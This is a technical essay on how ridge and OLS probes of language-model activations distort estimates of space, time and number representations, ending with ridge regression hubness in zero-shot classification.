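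A shortage of examples is a more plausible contributor. If four fifths of the New York names were in the training set, as in the world dataset, the 70B probe had about 15,900 examples for 8,192 dimensions. Suppose the dimensions were uncorrelated, had equal variance and carried equal shares of the signal. By the standard large-sample formula for ridge, a probe with the best λ would then have an R² of 0.36 if the population R² were about 0.57. OLS would reach only about 0.11 on the same data, by Tipton's formula.

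In that case, information loss would lower the response slope from 1 to 0.57, and even the best available penalty would lower it further to 0.36. Equal spreading is a pessimistic assumption. Barenholtz found that the top 300 of the 7B model's 4,096 principal components gave an R² of 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude on world places, while all the components together gave 0.88 for both. If New York's signal is similarly concentrated, fewer weights matter and the gap between 0.36 and the population R² is smaller.

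For years of death, we can estimate the calibration slope from a test that Barenholtz ran for another purpose. He replaced each prediction of the 7B probe with the mean prediction for figures who died in the same century, and R² rose from 0.78 to 0.94. Averaging within a century removes the scatter of individual predictions but leaves any pull toward the overall mean. Since only 0.4% of the variance in year of death lies within centuries, nearly all of the remaining error of 0.06 must come from errors in the century averages.

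If s is the response slope and the averages lie on a straight line, then (1 − s)² is about 0.056 and s is about 0.76. R² equals 2s − v, where v is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the targets. This gives v ≈ 0.75 and a calibration slope, s/v, of about 1.02. If the averages lie on a curve instead, the curvature accounts for part of the 0.06, so the true calibration slope is probably no higher than 1.02, apart from rounding in the published scores.

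The probe therefore shows no sign of overall over-shrinkage. For a figure who died 1,000 years before the average one, it still predicts a date about 240 years too late. As in the simulated examples, we can't tell from a calibration slope near 1 how much of this error comes from information loss and how much from a well-chosen penalty.

### Proximity error

Gurnee and Tegmark note that measuring error in kilometres can be misleading, because a 500 km error matters far more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. They therefore also report the proximity error. For each name, this is the fraction of all names whose predictions lie closer to that name's true location than its own prediction does. A perfect probe scores 0 and random predictions score 0.5.

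This measure is nearly insensitive to regularisation bias in sparse regions. The table shows why for a single normally distributed target that the activations determine exactly. Targets and distances are in standard deviations.

| True target | Distance error, k = 0.8 | Proximity error, k = 0.8 | Distance error, k = 0.2 | Proximity error, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 9.2% | 0.8 | 15.9% |
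| 2 | 0.4 | 2.1% | 1.6 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.13% | 2.4 | 0.13% |

The distance error grows and the proximity error falls as targets get further from the mean. Uniform shrinkage keeps the predictions in order, so for an extreme target, only the very few examples with even more extreme targets can have predictions closer to it. With k = 0.2, the probe predicts 0.6 for a target of 3, but the proximity error is the same as with k = 0.8.

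The measure is a reasonable test of whether a model can distinguish neighbouring places. But we need distances or the response slope to test whether the penalty has pulled remote places toward the centre.

### Leaving out a country

Gurnee and Tegmark considered how their probes might succeed even if the model contained no map. Suppose the model had only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could give each feature a weight equal to that country's latitude, and would then place every French town at the latitude of central France. The geography would come from the probe's training labels.

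To test this, they removed one country at a time from the training data, then used the refitted probe to locate the places in that country. They did the same with states, boroughs and time periods. The table gives the average proximity error for the 70B model.

| Dataset | What was left out | Error with it in training | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
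| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for missing countries more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. Larger models did no better at this, with errors of 0.170 for the 7B model and 0.156 for the 13B model. In Gurnee and Tegmark's plots, the predicted centre of a missing country lay in about the right direction but not in the right place.

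They took this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They added that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features for regions larger or smaller than countries could also explain the result.

Shrinkage in ridge regression may be a further explanation. If the places of one country are shifted by 5 units along a direction whose variance is only 0.04 elsewhere, and the country supplies 2% of the training data, the variance along that direction is about 0.53. With λ/n = 0.25, the shrinkage factor is 0.68. Without the country, the variance drops to 0.04 and the factor to 0.14. The refitted probe makes little use of the direction that distinguishes the missing country and relies on features that the country shares with others, such as those for its continent.

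If the penalty shrinks a country's latitude and longitude by the same fraction, the predicted centre moves closer to the training mean but stays in the same direction from it. That would match the description of right direction and wrong position. With a separate λ for each coordinate, the two fractions could differ more, which would also change the direction. The paper doesn't report how far the predicted centres lie from the training mean compared with the true ones, so we can't tell from its numbers whether the map was compressed.

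A synthetic target could help distinguish this explanation from memorised coordinates. One could fit a probe to all countries and use its predictions as the new target. This target is the same linear function of the activations everywhere, so there is no irregular conversion to memorise. One would then remove a country and refit with the λ used for the real target. If the predictions for that country show the same error as before, the loss of training variance is enough to explain the original result. If they are accurate, something else must be wrong with the real predictions, such as a conversion that differs from country to country.

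A sweep over λ on the real coordinates would then show whether the penalty causes the error. The world dataset has roughly 31,700 training names, so even OLS (λ = 0) has a unique solution for the 70B model. If the missing country moves outward to its true position as λ falls, its error was regularisation bias. It may instead stay where it is or move erratically, because the other countries may contain no evidence about the right weight for its distinguishing direction, in which case a weaker penalty cannot help.

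Barenholtz ran a stricter version of the test on the 7B model, leaving out whole continents. The pooled R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both under random splits. A probe that predicts only the training mean would also score below zero here, because leaving out the Americas, for instance, moves the mean longitude of the training data far to the east, away from the places to be predicted. The negative scores therefore don't show by themselves that the map is scrambled.

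Always predicting the mean longitude of the training places gives an R² of about −0.7, based on rough central longitudes for the five continents and Barenholtz's counts of places. This baseline misses the Americas by about 146 degrees, and the Llama-2 probe's median error there was 152.5 degrees. The probe therefore did little better than the baseline on longitude. We would expect this if the probe gave almost no weight to the directions that identify a missing continent, but Barenholtz did not examine the effect of λ, and the result is also consistent with memorised coordinates.

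Dates were easier to predict than places. When Barenholtz left out one fifth of the death years at a time, the pooled R² was 0.19. The median error was 97 to 133 years for the three middle periods, close to the 101 years under random splits, but 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. The middle periods have training examples both before and after them. So do nearly all the centuries that Gurnee and Tegmark left out, which probably explains why their error for historical figures barely changed.

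Gurnee and Tegmark also left out whole types of entity, such as all books or all films. The 70B model's proximity error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places, but from 0.159 to 0.271 for songs, films and books, where the rank correlation stayed high. They suggest that the probe got the order right but the overall level wrong, because the types are not equally common in every period. Such an error shifts all predictions by a similar amount, whereas a penalty moves predictions for early and late dates in opposite directions.

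### Why rank correlation recovered first

A probe on the full activations has thousands of weights and could memorise many of its training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also fitted probes to only the largest principal components. As they added components, the rank correlation between predictions and targets rose much faster than R². They took this difference as further evidence that the model represents space and time explicitly. On this view, a few strong components are enough to put places and dates in order, and the probe needs the others to convert that order into degrees or years.

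Much of the gap would appear without any conversion problem. A truncated probe does not shrink the components it keeps, so with enough data it is calibrated, and the correlation between its predictions and the targets is the square root of R². If both are normally distributed, the rank correlation is only slightly lower:

| R² | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
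| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

When a probe whose R² ends at 0.81 has reached an R² of 0.25, it has less than a third of its final R² but more than half of its final rank correlation. The two curves differ in this way even when the probe lacks only the information in the missing components. Comparing the rank correlation with the square root of R² would be more informative. A rank correlation well above that value would suggest that the predictions are in the right order but on a wrong or curved scale.

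Gurnee and Tegmark also observed that the first few components mainly separated types of entity, such as cities and lakes, which helps explain why a handful of components was not enough.

### How much the names give away

Two re-analyses from 2026 test how well the targets in Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) can be predicted without a language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used only the spelling of the names. He counted every sequence of two to four characters in each name, trained three kinds of model on the counts, and kept whichever did best on validation data. The last two columns give the share of the remaining variance that the published probes explain, calculated as (R² − spelling R²)/(1 − spelling R²).

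| Dataset | R² from spelling (95% interval) | Share of the rest, 7B | Share of the rest, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59–0.62) | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 (0.05–0.28) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 (0.43–0.47) | 0.21 | 0.54 |

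The probes clearly recover more information than spelling provides for world and US places, but not for New York. The 70B score of 0.359 for New York lies inside the interval for spelling alone, and the 7B score of 0.219 lies below it. Many New York names contain a borough or a number, and Garg concludes that the published scores can't distinguish a map of the city from such cues. The test with missing boroughs is consistent with this conclusion, since its error of 0.433 was not far from the 0.5 of random predictions.

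This changes how we should read the compressed map of New York. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model improved most on this dataset, and suggested that still larger models might form detailed maps of individual cities. The improvement could also come from better use of the words in the names. But Garg's result doesn't show that the activations lack a map. The penalty and the shortage of examples may both have lowered the probe's score. The comparison was also between a linear probe on the last token and the best of three models that saw the whole name, two of which were nonlinear.

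Barenholtz compared Llama-2-7B with static vectors. Besides the averaged word vectors described earlier, he used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a vector based on the words around links to it and on the articles it is linked with. On the names that have such a vector, probes on the Wikipedia2Vec vectors reached an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. Probes on Llama-2-7B reached 0.89 and 0.90 for the coordinates and 0.82 for year of death. The difference for year of death was too small to distinguish from chance.

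For places, R² understates the language model's advantage, because the model's median error was 758 km, against 2,448 km for the Wikipedia vectors. The comparison also favours the Wikipedia vectors because they already belong to the right person or place, whereas the model has to identify the person or place from the name.

Barenholtz argues that the language model's advantage lies mostly in sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. Predicting each place's location as the average of the training places in its country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the 7B probe's predictions correlated at only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude.

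Another of his experiments shows that these low correlations are partly due to how the probe was fitted. He used a linear model to predict the activations from the country label, subtracted those predictions from the activations, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. The new probe's overall R² was at most 0.01, but its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

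The subtraction shifts all activations from the same country by the same amount, which doesn't affect the within-country correlation. The new probe's weights would therefore order places within each country just as well on the original activations. So the original activations contain more information about local geography than the first probe recovered.

Only 3 to 4% of the variance in the coordinates lies within countries, so the first probe, which minimises total error, could reduce that error very little by ordering places correctly within a country. Errors about the country also scatter its predictions and can hide the local order. The penalty may add to the problem if local geography lies along weak components, but establishing this would require a sweep over λ. Gurnee and Tegmark describe supervised probes as an approximate upper bound on what a model represents, but for local geography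 their kind of probe recovers much less than the model represents.

### Curved representations of time and space

The nonlinear probes improved the 70B scores by at most 0.015 and did worse than the linear ones on three datasets. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly. The results are good evidence that a linear probe can read the coordinates about as accurately as a small neural network. But the activations may still follow a curve, because a curve can move steadily along one direction while bending in others.

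Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for such curves in Llama-2-7B with a method he calls the Manifold Probe. An ordinary probe predicts the year, whereas the Manifold Probe searches smooth functions of the year for the one that a linear function of the activations predicts best. It then finds the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A final regression finds the direction in the activations that goes with each function, and together these directions trace out the curve. The method centres the data, fits an intercept and penalises both large weights and wiggly functions.

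Modell applied the method to 29,503 songs, films and books and to 17,381 US places from the earlier datasets. For release dates, the best-predicted function was almost linear in the year at every layer, so the ordinary probe was close to the best single choice. The activations also encoded other functions of the year, and he could rotate the first five functions so that they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. For US places, he found a function of location that the activations predicted better than either latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions picked out individual states.

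To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell added the vector for a chosen year to the activations at the last token of each of 1,400 works' titles. He then measured the probability that the model would complete a sentence about the release date with a year within two years of the chosen one. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's true decade. It dropped sharply after layer 15 and disappeared by layer 20. The model remained about as likely as before to complete the sentence with a year, except when he steered toward the 1950s.

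A curved representation gives a penalty another way to distort extreme dates. Suppose that release years are spread evenly from 1950 to 2020, and let z run from −1 in 1950 to 1 in 2020. Suppose also that the activations contain just two functions of the year, sin(πz/2) with a large variance and sin(3πz/2) with a small one. The best linear probe is then

ẑ = 0.811 sin(πz/2) − 0.090 sin(3πz/2)

The probe has an R² of 0.998 and dates a work from 2020 to mid-2016. If the penalty removes the weaker function and leaves the other intact, R² falls only to 0.986, but the same work is dated to 2013. The error at the end of the range grows from 3.5 to 6.6 years. The calibration slope is 1 in both cases, so it would not reveal this error, just as it did not reveal the error for the curved encoding in the simulation.

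Longitude has a separate problem as a probe target, because it jumps by almost 360 degrees between neighbouring places on either side of the 180th meridian. The forum post *There is a globe in your LLM* describes probes that instead predict a landmark's position in three-dimensional space, where the coordinates have no such jump. Comparing the two kinds of probe near the 180th meridian could show how much of the error there comes from the choice of target.

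## The size of numbers in language models

An arithmetic prompt contains exact numbers, whereas a language model can represent a town's position only approximately, so researchers can test whether the activations hold a number's exact value. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) tested this in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, using Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, an open model from Mistral AI.

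They generated 9,000 addition problems, each with two numbers of equal length, and included 1,000 problems for each length from 2 to 10 digits. At every layer they fitted a ridge probe with an intercept to the activations at a number's last digit. The target was the number's base-2 logarithm, because the raw values cover too wide a range for a stable fit. They trained on 80% of the problems and fixed λ at 0.1 for every layer.

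At every layer, R² and the correlation between predictions and targets were very high, but fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number. Precision was best in the intermediate layers and fell in the late ones. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 units had no clear advantage. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the models may use a partly nonlinear code or may encode numbers imprecisely. Both explanations attribute the error to the models, but some of it may come from how the probes were fitted.

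### A strict criterion

If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, the log target has a mean of 18.9 (about 475,000 before taking the log) and a standard deviation of 8.6. Differences between numbers of the same length account for only 1% of its variance, so a probe that recovered only the number of digits would reach an R² of 0.99. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions formed horizontal bands for numbers of the same length.

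A control experiment shows that the activations contain more information about a number than its length. For each problem, Zhu and colleagues drew a random number with as many digits as the two numbers in the prompt, and fitted probes to it in the same way. The errors were consistently larger than for the real numbers. Because the random number had the same length as the real ones, information about length could not produce this gap.

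A prediction must be within 0.0144 log units, on a range of about 30, to be accurate to 1%. The table shows how often a probe would be this accurate if its errors were normally distributed.

| R² | Standard deviation of error (log units) | Predictions within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 0.27 | 4% |
| 0.9999 | 0.086 | 13% |
| 0.99999 | 0.027 | 40% |

A probe can fail this test with very little shrinkage. With k = 0.999 and no other error, it estimates 10 as 10.11, which is outside the limit. Its estimates for numbers near 10 billion are 0.99% too low, which leaves almost no room for other error. With k = 0.998, just over half of all the numbers fail, even though R² is 0.999996.

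Whether λ = 0.1 shrinks the weights this much depends on the variance of the activations. With 7,200 training examples, λ/n is 0.000014, so a component with variance 1 loses 0.0014% of its weight, and one with variance 0.007 loses 0.2%. The published results don't include these variances, but the calibration slope would show whether the weights shrank this much. With 900 test numbers and errors this small, the slope's standard error would be about 0.0001, so a slope of 1.002 would be easy to distinguish from 1.

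### Too few examples for the dimensions

Error in a probe can also come from too little regularisation. If λ = 0.1 is negligible, the probes are effectively OLS. For normally distributed activations with d dimensions and n training examples, OLS adds an expected error of

noise variance × d/(n − d − 1)

Here the noise is the part of the target that the best linear function of the activations can't predict. The formula holds no matter how unequal the components' variances are, because rescaling the activations doesn't change OLS predictions.

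For Llama-2-7B, with 4,096 dimensions, the added error is 1.3 times the noise variance, which makes the total error 2.3 times the noise variance. A probe that gets just under 50% of its predictions within 1% would get nearly 70% with unlimited data. Some of the imprecision that Zhu and colleagues observed may therefore come from the size of their training set.

The 13B model has 5,120 dimensions, which raises the added error to about 2.5 times the noise variance. If both models encoded numbers equally well, a probe on the 13B model would have about 1.5 times the squared error of one on the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues found that the 13B model had no advantage on any probing metric, and concluded that the ability to encode numbers is consistent across model sizes. But the 13B model's activations could contain a third less noise than the 7B model's and still give the same score.

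This calculation assumes a negligible penalty, and no one has tested it on these models. A simple test would be to refit the 7B probe on 5,760 examples, which would give both models the same ratio of examples to dimensions. If the 13B model then does better, its extra dimensions had hidden an advantage. A difference in dimensions can't explain why Mistral-7B outscored Llama-2-7B, because both have 4,096.

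The same problem is more severe in Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*. They gave the model sequences of numbers whose successive differences repeat, and used OLS to read one difference and the last number from the activations. With 4,500 training examples and 4,096 dimensions, the total error is 11 times the noise variance by the formula. Their R² for the difference stabilised above 0.8, and an R² of 0.8 would correspond to a population R² of about 0.98.

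Chowdhury and colleagues used control probes to predict the difference from a later position in the sequence. The R² was negative, and they concluded that there was no meaningful linear relationship. But by the same formula, the expected R² is negative whenever the population R² is below 0.91, so the later position could contain most of the information and still produce a negative R².

### One penalty for every layer

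Activations in the residual stream often grow with depth, which would weaken the effect of the fixed λ used by Zhu and colleagues. If activations are ten times larger in a late layer than in an early one, λ = 0.1 in the late layer has the same effect as λ = 0.001 in the early one. Shrinkage would then be weakest in the late layers, so it would be unlikely to cause the lower precision there.

The weaker penalty could instead lower precision by increasing estimation error. Suppose that half of the 4,096 components carry no information about the number and have a variance of 0.000001 in an early layer. The penalty shrinks their weights to 7% of their OLS values, so they have almost no effect on the probe, and its added error is about 0.4 times the noise variance. In a late layer with activations ten times larger, the weights keep 88% of their OLS values, and the added error approaches the OLS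 level of 1.3 times the noise variance. If the activations are equally noisy in both layers, a probe with 45% of its predictions within 1% in the early layer would have only about 36% within 1% in the late layer.

Something else probably contributes to the decline, because Chowdhury and colleagues also found that the last number became harder to read after layer 8. The scale of the activations can't explain this, because they used OLS probes. However, their small training set would exaggerate the drop. A fall in population R² from 0.991 to 0.982 would be enough to lower the measured R² from 0.9 to 0.8. To compare layers fairly, a researcher should choose λ separately for each one and use enough examples to keep estimation error small.

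### Why precision fell with length

Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits, so Zhu and colleagues tested how a number's value builds up as the model reads it. They fitted a probe at each digit of 8-digit numbers to predict the value of the digits so far. At the 3 in 12345678, for instance, the target was 123. As the sequence got longer, the share of predictions within 1% of the target fell sharply, while R², correlation and mean squared error stayed stable.

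These results can both be true because, when R² is near 1, a tiny change in it can accompany a large change in the share of predictions within 1% of the true value. All the numbers in this test have the same length, so the log target has a standard deviation of only about 0.85. With normal errors, a fall in R² from 0.9999 to 0.999, which is too small to notice on a plot from 0 to 1, would reduce that share from 91% to 41%.

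Shrinkage toward the mean is probably not the cause here. Apart from the first digit or two, the log targets have nearly the same spread at every position, so a given k causes nearly the same errors. The largest distance from the mean is about 2.2 log units, so shrinkage of 0.1% would move a prediction by at most 0.0022. A better explanation is that the first three digits determine a number to within 1%, so at the eighth digit the activations must still carry precise information from five or more tokens earlier.

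The number of examples may matter too. If the 8-digit numbers came from the main dataset, the probes had only 800 training examples for at least 4,096 dimensions. Short sequences have so few possible values (90 for two digits) that most test values would also occur in training, which would help the probe. Long sequences would have almost no such overlap.

### What a log target does to large numbers

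When a penalty shrinks a log prediction toward its mean, the predicted number is

x̂ = G(x/G)ᵏ

where G is the geometric mean of the training numbers, here about 475,000. With k = 0.99, the probe reads 10 as 11.1 and 10 billion as 9.05 billion. The second error is almost a billion, but it amounts to only 0.14 log units, and R² is 0.9999. A plot on logarithmic axes would therefore hide it.

With the raw number as the target, the same k would cause an error of only about 93 million at 10 billion. The relative error would be much larger for small numbers, because the penalty would pull predictions towards the training mean of 679 million. Even with k = 0.999, the probe would predict about 679,000 for 10. The log target thus increases the error from the penalty for the largest numbers but makes predictions of small ones usable.

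A log target may also suit the activations better. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B, differences between the logarithms explained 83 to 88% of the variation in these distances, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14 to 32%.

Zhu and colleagues used only log targets, and their study agrees with Cacioli's about the logarithm. Cacioli, however, says they found that a linear target worked best, and presents this result as a reconciliation with theirs. The word "linearly" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper describes how the probe reads the activations, not the target.

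A probe with thousands of weights can fit many functions of a number, so a good fit to a log target is not by itself evidence of logarithmic spacing. Cacioli's ridge probe, fitted to 26 values in 4,096 dimensions, reached an R² of 1.0 at every layer. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found compressed spacing with principal components but not with partial least squares, whose directions depend on the target.

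### Numbers in different notations

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested whether models represent numbers such as 580 and 5.7 × 10² on a common scale. Using λ = 1 and 8,000 training problems, they fitted ridge probes to log targets in seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their λ/n is nine times as large as in the earlier study, although the effective penalty again depends on the activations.

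At the best layer of Mistral-7B, the median relative error was about 2.3%, and R² was above 0.998 for decimals and scientific notation together. Probes trained on only one notation did poorly on the other. A probe trained on decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals.

Yuchi and colleagues also used the predicted values to decide which of two numbers was larger. Across all models, this worked no better than guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. Uniform shrinkage can't explain this, because it keeps the predictions in order. Normally distributed errors with a median of 2.3% would also be too small to explain it, since the probe would still order two numbers 7% apart correctly about 93% of the time. However, the 2.3% figure comes from one layer of one model, and a median doesn't show how large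 the largest errors are.

A classifier trained directly on the comparison reached over 90% accuracy, but the models were right only 50 to 70% of the time when asked which number was larger. The activations therefore contained information that the answers did not reflect, even though the regression probe was too noisy to compare close numbers.

Numbers from scientific papers were much harder. With 4,000 training examples, Mistral-7B's probe had a median error of 19.06%, a correlation of 0.71 and an R² of 0.51. Yuchi and colleagues treat R² as the square of the correlation, but for linear regression the two are guaranteed to be equal only for OLS on its own training data. On held-out data, R² is lower than the squared correlation r² by r²(1 − 1/c)², where c is the calibration slope, and lower still if the average prediction differs from the average true value.

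If Yuchi and colleagues calculated R² from the prediction errors, the calibration slope is between about 0.9 and 1.1, because 0.51 is close to 0.71². The response slope is then about 0.5, so for a number 1,000 times the geometric mean, the probe predicts, on average, a value only about 30 times the geometric mean. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in a paper may occupy different subspaces. But the probe also had fewer examples than dimensions, so its errors don't reliably measure what the model lacks.

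### Digits on a circle

A model may represent a number's digits separately, either instead of or as well as its overall size. Levy and Geva (2024) found in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. This makes sense if the model sometimes gets a single digit wrong, but would be surprising if it added noisy magnitudes.

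They placed the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle and trained linear probes to predict both coordinates of each digit's position. The angle of the predicted point gives the digit. For numbers up to 2,000, this method recovered every digit in 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral-7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Placing the whole number on a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

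The failure of the single circle is weak evidence against a representation of overall size. A digit is read correctly if its angle is off by less than 18 degrees, but a whole number on a single circle allows an error of less than 0.09 degrees. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 8.5 degrees would give three correct digits 90% of the time and the correct whole number 0.8% of the time. The results for other bases are stronger evidence, because base 9 allows slightly larger errors than base 10, yet accuracy in most other bases did not exceed about 20%.

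Uniform shrinkage doesn't affect a circular probe if the digits are equally common, because multiplying both coordinates by k leaves the angle unchanged. It can cause errors in a probe that predicts the digit itself and rounds the result. With k = 0.8, such a probe would predict 0.9 for 0 and 8.1 for 9, which round to 1 and 8.

A rounding probe would fail on a circular code even without a penalty. The best linear function of the two coordinates has an R² of 0.63, but it predicts 5.5 for 9, 7.1 for 8 and 7.7 for 7. No prediction falls inside the correct rounding interval, and only those for 4 and 5 reach its edge. This may explain a result in Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They tried to read the hundreds digit of a sum from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Their linear probe, which used λ = 0.1 from Zhu and colleagues, performed poorly at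 every layer, while circular probes, logistic regression and a small neural network reached about 92%. If the digits do lie on a circle, tuning λ would not have fixed the linear probe.

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the low accuracy reported in earlier work to the probe. It studies input embeddings, the vectors with which a model begins processing each token, for the numbers 0 to 999. A probe built from sine and cosine waves identified numbers it had not been trained on almost perfectly in nearly every model, and did better than linear probes trained to predict the number or its logarithm. One exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings hardly showed the wave pattern.

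The linear and wave-based probes differed in more than the shape they assumed for the code. Each number has only one embedding, so the linear probes had at most 950 training examples for thousands of dimensions, and Kadlčík and colleagues fitted them by least squares. The wave-based probe first compressed the embeddings to 100 dimensions and used weight decay, which penalises large weights. It also chose from a list of 1,000 numbers, whereas the linear probes had to come within 0.5 of the right value. Testing a tuned ridge probe on the same embeddings would help separate the effect of the assumed code from that of the fitting method.

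A probe can fail to read a number's digits even when the number embeddings contain wave patterns. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, on the same data. The period-10 pattern was stronger in the LSTM, but a linear classifier could read the last digit only from the transformer. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit varied so much along the relevant directions that the groups overlapped. The best separation between groups along any single direction, a measure that involves no penalty, was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer.

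## Mapping image features to word vectors

A linear probe can predict a vector instead of a single number, with one set of weights for each coordinate. Researchers often evaluate such a probe by nearest-neighbour retrieval, taking the candidate vector closest to the prediction as the answer. Shrinkage can then make a correct answer wrong by changing which candidate is nearest, even if it would not change the order of scalar predictions.

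Zero-shot classification assigns images to classes that had no examples in the training data. One method uses ridge regression to learn a map from the image features computed by a neural network to the word vectors of the training classes, such as the vector for "horse". To label a photograph of a new animal, the researcher maps its features into the word space and picks the nearest word. Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, argue that this is the wrong direction for the regression because it produces hubs, which are words that are the nearest neighbours of far too many images.

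### How shrinkage changes the nearest word

Suppose that all vectors are measured from the training mean, the right word is at (3, 0), and the map halves it, predicting (1.5, 0). A wrong word at (0.8, 0) is 0.7 away from the prediction, while the right word is 1.5 away. The wrong word is therefore nearer, even though the image features determined the right one exactly, because the map shrinks the predictions but not the candidate word vectors.

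With a uniform shrinkage factor k, the prediction for a word at distance L from the origin lies (1 − k)L from that word, so the wrong word is chosen if any other candidate is closer. If k is below 0.5, a word at the origin is closer than the right word for every image. Uniform shrinkage does no harm if all candidates have the same length, because the nearest candidate is then the one at the smallest angle to the prediction.

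### Why mapped points shrink

Let the columns of A be the centred image features of the training examples, and the columns of B their centred word vectors. The ridge map is M = BAᵀ(AAᵀ + λI)⁻¹, so the mapped training points are

MA = BH, where H = Aᵀ(AAᵀ + λI)⁻¹A

The singular values of H, which are the factors by which it can stretch a vector, are the shrinkage factors of the features' principal components, plus some zeros. None exceeds 1, and therefore

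‖MA‖₂ ≤ ‖B‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the largest singular value. For centred data, this measures the spread along the direction of greatest variance. The same reasoning applies to every other direction in the word space, so the mapped training points never vary more than the true word vectors along any of them.

Shigeto and colleagues point out that the inequality also holds for OLS, so weakening the penalty can't remove the shrinkage completely. The remaining shrinkage comes from information loss. If the features explain a share r² of the variance in every target coordinate, ideal predictions are about r times as long as the targets, and a uniform penalty shortens them further, to about k·r times the targets' length.

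The theorem covers only the training examples. Shigeto and colleagues infer that new images are also likely to be mapped too close to the origin, but sampling noise can have the opposite effect. With 5,000 training examples, 4,096 dimensions and r² = 0.8, OLS predictions for new examples would have about 1.7 times the variance of the targets.

### Which direction gives fewer hubs

Suppose the candidates have d independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean zero and standard deviation s. Their squared lengths then have standard deviation s²√(2d). Take two candidates whose squared lengths differ by γ of these standard deviations, or γs²√(2d). If a query has mean zero and is unrelated to either candidate, its expected squared distance to each is its own expected squared length plus the candidate's squared length. The expected squared distance to the shorter candidate is therefore smaller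 by γs²√(2d), so short candidates tend to become hubs.

The size of this advantage depends on how widely the queries are spread. If their coordinates have standard deviation t, the share of queries closer to the shorter candidate is approximately Φ(γs/2t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this share for γ = 2.

| Spread of queries relative to candidates (t/s) | Queries closer to the shorter candidate |
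|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 69% |

The usual regression, from image features to word vectors, shrinks the mapped images. These are the queries, so t/s is below 1. Shigeto and colleagues propose predicting image features from word vectors instead. The regression then shrinks the mapped words, which are the candidates, while the queries are the original image features, so t/s is above 1 and hubs are less likely.

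They also give an argument that doesn't involve hubs. If words are denser near the origin, a prediction that lands closer to the origin than the right word has more competitors around it than one that lands the same distance beyond the right word. Squared error penalises both misses equally, but shrinkage makes the first kind more common.

### The experiments

Shigeto and colleagues tested both directions on three tasks. In the synthetic task, they generated 10,000 random 3,000-dimensional vectors and projected each at random into two 300-dimensional spaces. They then used regression to match the two projections of each vector, with 8,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing. The translation task was to match words from six languages to English words, using 500-dimensional word vectors. The image task used photographs of 50 animal classes, 40 for training and 10 for testing.

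To measure hubs, they counted how often each candidate came first and calculated the skewness of these counts. High skewness means that a few candidates came first far more often than the rest. The "adjusted" column shows results for the usual direction with a distance measure that makes neighbour relations more symmetrical.

| Task | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, adjusted | Accuracy, reversed | Skewness, usual | Skewness, reversed |
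|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 13.8% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 24.19 | 0.46 |
| Czech to English | 0.7% | 7.2% | 31.5% | 50.29 | 11.91 |
| French to English | 0.3% | 3.5% | 36.6% | 67.79 | 2.56 |
| Russian to English | 0.2% | 2.1% | 21.9% | 95.05 | 4.28 |
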